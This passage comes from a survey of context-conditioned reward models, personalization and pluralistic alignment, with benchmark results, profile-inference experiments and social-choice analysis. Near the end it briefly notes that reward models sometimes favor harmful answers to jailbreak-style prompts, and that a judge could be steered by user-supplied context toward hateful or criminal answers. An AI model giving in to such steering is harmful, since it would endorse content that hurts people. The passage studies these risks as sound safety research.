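Reward models may ignore context because of their training data. *DARM* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that they learn to do so from examples in which the context hardly affects how good an answer is. It added a training term that makes the same answer's score depend more on the context. RPR addresses the problem through the data instead.

### Later models and harder contexts

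The 2024 scores are for models that newer ones have long since replaced. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to follow written principles, such as favoring clear language without jargon. The model reads a principle, a prompt and a list of answers, reasons in writing, and then scores and ranks them all. During training, it produced several evaluations of each list, and the algorithm reinforced those that came closest to a reference ranking.

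On RABench, the researchers' test set of 50 new principles, RewardAnything ranked 81.9 percent of pairs correctly. GPT-4.1 reached 82.5 percent, and three conventional reward models scored between 63 and 71 percent. GPT-4.1 had some advantage because it was one of four language models whose consensus supplied the labels, which human annotators then checked. Without written reasoning, RewardAnything's accuracy fell to 73.9 percent. A version given no principles in training or testing still reached 67.4 percent, so RABench is a less strict test of context than RPR.

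A stated principle can also correct a known bias toward style. In the hard part of RM-Bench, another benchmark, the wrong answer is longer and better formatted than the right one. Given a principle that puts accuracy before style, RewardAnything scored 84.4 percent. Qwen3-8B, the model it was built from, scored 74.4 percent with the same principle. A leading conventional reward model scored 52.6 percent.

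Example choices can also serve as context. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that reads a set of earlier choices before judging. When those choices reversed the usual preferences about safety and helpfulness, the model followed the reversal more closely as it saw more examples.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 on answers written to satisfy or violate a particular user's wishes. Gemini 3 Flash, which had written all the answers, scored highest at 75.9 percent. The judges did not see the user's profile in this main test, so a model's score reflects how often a general preference happens to match the user's, not how well it judges with the user's context. The rejected answers were also somewhat worse in general, with human ratings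 for helpfulness of 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.9 or more for the chosen ones.

EVALUESTEER supplies the profile, but accuracy dropped sharply when judges were given all of it, which suggests that finding the relevant facts is harder than applying them. Ghate and colleagues tested six judges, including GPT-4.1-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Reasoning before the verdict raised GPT-4.1-Mini's accuracy by 5 to 6 points when the profile included values, but did not help Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ran with its built-in thinking turned off.

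The researchers also created cases in which one answer matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style. Without instructions about which to prioritize, the judges chose the style-matching answer more often, by an average of 33 points. The full profile contains far more statements about values than about style, but the bias remained when the researchers used four of each. The benchmark counts the value-matching answer as correct, but choosing style may not be an error when the profile doesn't rank the two.

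Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, tested whether judges recognize when the criteria don't settle which answer is better. They told six open-weight models which of two answers was better on each of five criteria. If each answer was better on at least one, the judge had to declare the result undetermined, and the instructions forbade choosing the answer that won on more criteria. With reasoning turned off, the models still picked a winner in 9 to 81 percent of 1,345 such conflicts. In all 577 cases where a model's pick stayed the same when the answers were shown in the opposite order, it chose the answer that won on more criteria.

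Reasoning almost eliminated these violations, leaving 2 in 9,720 judgments by the three models tested with it. Real answers were harder, because the judge also had to decide how well each one met the criteria. GPT-6.1-sol, a recent OpenAI model, picked a winner in 16 of 45 conflicts from the MultiPref dataset even though the rule prohibited this. In some of these cases, it may have rated the answers differently from the human raters and so found no conflict.

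## Where the context comes from, and how to serve people who disagree

Users rarely write down a criterion or describe their situation in full, so a system that relies on context often has to infer it. Pitis and colleagues tested this kind of inference on 1,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, using criteria that GPT-4 Turbo wrote in two ways.

### Guessing the criterion behind a vote

In one version, GPT-4 Turbo received the prompt and both answers but not the user's vote. It decided which answer was better, then wrote a criterion that would lead another judge to the same decision. In the other version, it also received the user's vote and wrote the criterion the user had most likely applied. The judges received only the criterion.

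| Judge | No criterion | Guessed criterion | Criterion written after seeing the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model (7B) | 77.6% | 79.3% | 85.9% |
| CARM (7B) | 77.2% | 78.1% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 77.8% | 78.8% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 77.1% | 85.8% |

The guessed criteria helped CARM match only nine more votes in 1,000 and left it slightly behind the original model. GPT-4 Turbo gained more, perhaps because a specific criterion reduced the number of tied ratings.

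The 90.9 percent doesn't measure how well CARM would predict a new vote, because the criterion reveals which response the user chose. If a user chose a recipe with metric weights over one that measures in cups, GPT-4 Turbo could write "Gives ingredients in grams", and almost any judge would then pick the same recipe. This would work even if the user had chosen at random.

Part of the 12.8-point gap between CARM's two scores comes from context that a better guesser could have inferred from the prompt, and part comes from information in the vote itself, which nobody could have known in advance. The test doesn't show how much each contributed. It does suggest that context inference, the second term in the error bound, was a bigger obstacle than judging, since CARM usually matched the vote when it had a criterion that fitted.

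The guessed criteria also reflected GPT-4 Turbo's own verdicts, so a judge that followed them perfectly would repeat those verdicts, including the wrong ones. This may be why CARM gained less from the criteria than the original model did.

### Inferring a profile from past choices

One prompt gives little evidence about a person, but many of their preferences probably carry over from one request to the next. A system could then infer a profile once and reuse it.

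Pitis and colleagues created five artificial users to test this idea. They drew 20 sets of 20 RPR training queries, picked the preferred answers at random, and had GPT-4 Turbo describe a user who would make each set of choices. GPT-4 Turbo then judged 40 queries as each user would, twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time. The researchers dropped the four profiles whose judgments matched across the two orders less than 80 percent of the time. From the other 16, they chose five that differed from one another on more than a fifth of the queries.

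Each profile is a paragraph describing a user's general preferences. For example, user 2 wants precise, direct answers without personal anecdotes, while user 4 likes storytelling and poetic language. GPT-4 Turbo labeled the RPR test set in the role of each user. It also labeled some training queries, then tried to reconstruct each profile from a few of those choices. The table shows how often CARM matched the test labels when given each version of the profile.

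| User | No profile | From 2 choices | From 8 choices | From 32 choices | True profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.9% | 68.4% | 66.7% | 78.8% | 80.8% |
| 2 | 78.0% | 86.4% | 86.3% | 89.2% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 55.5% | 66.9% | 76.4% | 81.5% |
| 4 | 37.0% | 51.2% | 67.8% | 75.9% | 80.1% |
| 5 | 53.0% | 57.1% | 60.1% | 60.5% | 67.2% |
| Mean | 52.8% | 63.7% | 69.6% | 76.2% | 80.3% |

On average, two choices gave 40 percent of the improvement from the true profile, and 32 choices gave 85 percent. Most of the early gain came from users 3 and 4, who like creative answers and whose tastes conflicted with CARM's defaults. The result for two choices depends heavily on which two they are, with a standard error of about 5 points.

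The results are weak for user 5. Even with the true profile, CARM matched only 67.2 percent of the labels, and no other judge did better. The profile describes someone who values practicality, inclusivity, personalization, privacy, humor and a good story in balance, so it gives a judge little help in choosing between a practical answer and one that tells a good story. Many real people may be closer to user 5 than to user 2.

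The experiment is also circular. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the profiles, labeled the data and reconstructed the profiles, using the same prompt to write and reconstruct them. A reconstructed profile is therefore likely to use the same traits and vocabulary as the original. The results show that a paragraph can summarize how one model plays a role across many prompts, but people may be less consistent and harder to describe.

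### Past choices without a written profile

A system can also skip the written profile and put the user's past choices directly into the reward model's input. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, found that models trained this way made little use of which answer the user had preferred. They took correct predictions and swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the user's history, so that it described someone with the opposite tastes. About 86 percent of the predictions stayed the same.

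The models did use the histories in some way. On one dataset, a model with half a billion parameters reached 97 percent accuracy on its training data with the histories and 48 percent without them. But it got only 53 percent of new queries right. Wang and colleagues suspect that it relied on shortcuts, such as which questions a user had asked before. The swap test results partly reflect this poor accuracy, since a lucky guess need not change when the history does.

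Their alternative, P-TTT, stores the history in a small part of the model's weights, W. For each past choice, it takes the model's internal representations of the chosen answer, k⁺, and the rejected answer, k⁻, and makes the update

W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

where v is a direction associated with high reward and η sets the size of the step. New answers that resemble the user's chosen answers then score higher, and those that resemble rejected ones score lower. Swapping the labels reverses the update, and in the swap test about 78 percent of predictions changed.

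With the same small model, P-TTT scored 75, 64 and 61 percent on three datasets. Putting past choices in the input scored 53, 60 and 51 percent, and summarizing the user's preferences in words scored 52, 59 and 51 percent. This is discouraging for written profiles, but Wang and colleagues tested only simulated users and models with at most about a billion parameters. The Bayesian reward model described earlier did follow reversed examples, so the failure isn't inherent to giving past choices as input.

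### Asking the user

Conversation is slower than collecting a list of choices, but it can reveal reasons that the list leaves out. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) had GPT-3.5 interview people about how an AI agent should behave. Participants saw a few varied examples of behavior and explained what was right or wrong with each. The model suggested which features seemed to matter to them and offered others to consider. After they replied, it asked about the example it was least sure of. A language model then used the whole conversation as context to judge new cases.

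In one study, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples among other agents' orchards was "respectful". The method matched their later judgments with 68 percent balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight, compared with 59 percent for a version without the reflective dialogue. In the other study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, and the method scored 65 percent, compared with 53 percent without the dialogue. The conversations averaged about 16 minutes in the first study and 18 in the second.

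Whether that time is well spent depends on how much people differ. Participants in the apple study together used 12 different features to define respect, and only one pair used exactly the same set. A small neural network trained on everyone's labels did no better than chance, while separate networks trained on 30 labels per person reached 59 percent. In the car study, people agreed more, and both kinds of network reached 77 to 79 percent, well above the 65 percent reached with the conversation. At the speed participants worked, 30 labels would have taken about seven minutes.

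The interviews also changed some participants' minds. Blair and colleagues see this as a benefit, since people often work out their preferences only when they have to state them. But it also means the interviewer can influence the preferences it is supposed to record. The participants all came from one university, and none of them judged answers from a language model.

### Three kinds of pluralism

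These methods adapt a system to one person. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which a model can serve people who disagree. Suppose users ask whether voting should be compulsory:

- An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable positions. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.
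- A steerably pluralistic model answers from a specified perspective, such as a libertarian one.
- A distributionally pluralistic model answers "yes" as often as people in a chosen population do.

Conditioning on a context mainly serves steerable pluralism, with the context as the specified perspective. It could also support Overton pluralism if a system wrote an answer for each context and combined them, or distributional pluralism if it sampled contexts in proportion to how common they are. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) pursues Overton pluralism more directly by training a single small model to give several perspectives.

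Researchers disagree about whether personalization counts as pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies it as steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat it as a separate goal, because predicting one user's choices doesn't show that a system represents disagreement in a population.

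They also warn that a model can respond to a profile without representing anyone faithfully. If told that a user is elderly, it might change its answer to fit a stereotype. To rule this out, researchers need to compare the model's answers with what people in that group actually chose. By this standard, the experiment with five artificial users is weak evidence, since the profiles don't belong to real people.

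Correct answers may not show which values a model applied. In one domain studied in *Whose Alignment?* (2026), models were similarly accurate but differed greatly in how well their decision process followed an organization's values.

### What happens when training pools the contexts

Steering cannot settle every disagreement, because sometimes one answer has to serve everyone. A company may need a single default for users it knows nothing about, or a forum may need one moderation policy. In these cases, some rule must combine the contexts, and ordinary preference training already includes such a rule.

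Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard training ranks answers by the Borda rule when the labels come from several hidden contexts. This voting rule scores each answer by its average win rate against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and that training can adjust each answer's score freely. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short version of the proof. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate.

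With only two answers, the Borda rule picks whichever wins more votes. Suppose that 60 percent of contexts favor answer A by 2 and 40 percent favor answer B by 4. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the share of labels that favor A is

0.6 × σ(2) + 0.4 × σ(−4) = 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 53.6 percent

so training on the pooled labels puts A ahead, by about 0.14. Expected utility gives

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4

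and favors B. As in the earlier example of novices and experts, the votes understate how strongly the minority prefers its answer.

A third answer can change the Borda result. Suppose C is worse than B by 4 in the majority's contexts and by 2 in the minority's, where it still beats A by 2. If training compares all three pairs equally often, A wins 59 percent of its comparisons and B wins 70 percent, so B now ranks first. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, and C is worse than B in every context. Expected utility favors B by 0.4 with or without C.

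More labels of the same kind would not reveal the expected utilities, because a slight preference shared by everyone can produce the same split in labels as a strong disagreement. Halpern and colleagues describe recent work showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per annotator instead of one can be enough to identify the different types of annotator. Stated contexts would also help by showing which labels belong together.

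### Expected utility and juries

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example where the minority's stronger preference should probably count. A company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These high-income customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This spares most users a small annoyance but deprives others of information they need to pay for college.

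But expected utility can also give a small group with extreme preferences too much influence, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. It also rewards exaggeration, although they note that the Borda rule can give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences too.

Another problem with using Bradley-Terry scores as utilities is that they don't show how much someone cares about a choice. A gap of 4 means that someone would pick B 98 percent of the time, but that could be because they strongly need B or because B is obviously better in a way they barely care about. Expected utility also needs accurate gaps, and the RPR tests did not measure whether the gaps are accurate.

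In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), a developer explicitly chooses whom to represent by deciding how many jury seats go to annotators with particular characteristics. A model predicts how each annotator would judge a case, and the system repeatedly draws juries with the chosen composition. It averages the predicted judgments within each jury and takes the median of those averages.

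The jury in the example has three seats for the majority and two for the minority, so it would choose A by three votes to two if its members cast simple votes. If they reported strengths of preference instead, the average would be −0.4 and the jury would choose B. Moving one seat from the minority to the majority would raise the average to +0.8 and change the verdict to A. Someone using a jury therefore still has to choose between counting votes and weighing strengths, but anyone can see who has a seat.

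Pitis and colleagues present the Borda rule, expected utility and jury learning as options for combining a model's separate judgments for each context, but they do not test any of these methods. Their experiments give the judge one context at a time and never combine several into a shared decision.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a different approach, which predicts a range of scores for each answer without identifying the contexts. They used data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25 percent of the time. Comparing answers by the low end of their predicted ranges cut this to 13 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 percent. Developers can use a wide range as a sign that people disagree, but they can't use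 it to determine which context applies to a given user.

### Who decides which contexts count?

Splitting a judgment into contexts gives power to whoever chooses the contexts. Wu and Bodhwani point out that if every perspective gets equal weight, dividing one in two increases its influence. In the example, weighting the two contexts equally gives an average of −1, which favors B. If someone divides the majority's context into three nearly identical ones, the average becomes +0.5 and A wins.

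Defenders can reply that ordinary training involves the same choice, hidden in which annotators a company hires and which pairs it shows them. Written contexts and weights at least give outsiders something to dispute. That is a good argument for transparency, but it doesn't make the weights fair. Sorensen and colleagues suggest using established social science methods to select a representative jury, but someone must still decide which population the jury should represent.

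Some conflicts remain even when everyone knows the full context. Two people can understand a forum's purpose and members equally well and still disagree about whether to allow a cruel joke. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) treats human values as incommensurable, meaning no common scale can measure them all. On that view, averaging scores across people is a mistake. An assistant can often lay out the competing positions, but a moderator still has to keep the joke or delete it.

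### Privacy and limits

Inferring context from past choices also threatens privacy. A few dozen choices may reveal a user's politics, religion or health, even if the user never mentioned them. User 5's profile includes a preference for personalization, "but not at the expense of privacy and security".

Written profiles have an advantage over P-TTT's weights because users can read them, correct them and ask for them to be deleted. A system can also ask for context about the current request instead of keeping a profile. This may improve accuracy, since the judges in EVALUESTEER did much better with only the relevant preferences than with a full profile.

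A judge that follows any context is also dangerous because a user could supply a context that favors hateful answers or instructions for a crime. In the adversarial tests described earlier, a judge succeeded when it preferred bad answers on request. That is a sensible way to measure steerability, but a deployed system also needs to refuse some requests. Sorensen and colleagues favor systems that can adapt to many perspectives "within an acceptable range".

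A separate safety check that ignores the user's context can enforce such a range. But context sometimes determines what is safe, as when a nurse asks about lethal doses of a drug. Even then, a system usually cannot verify that the person asking is a nurse.
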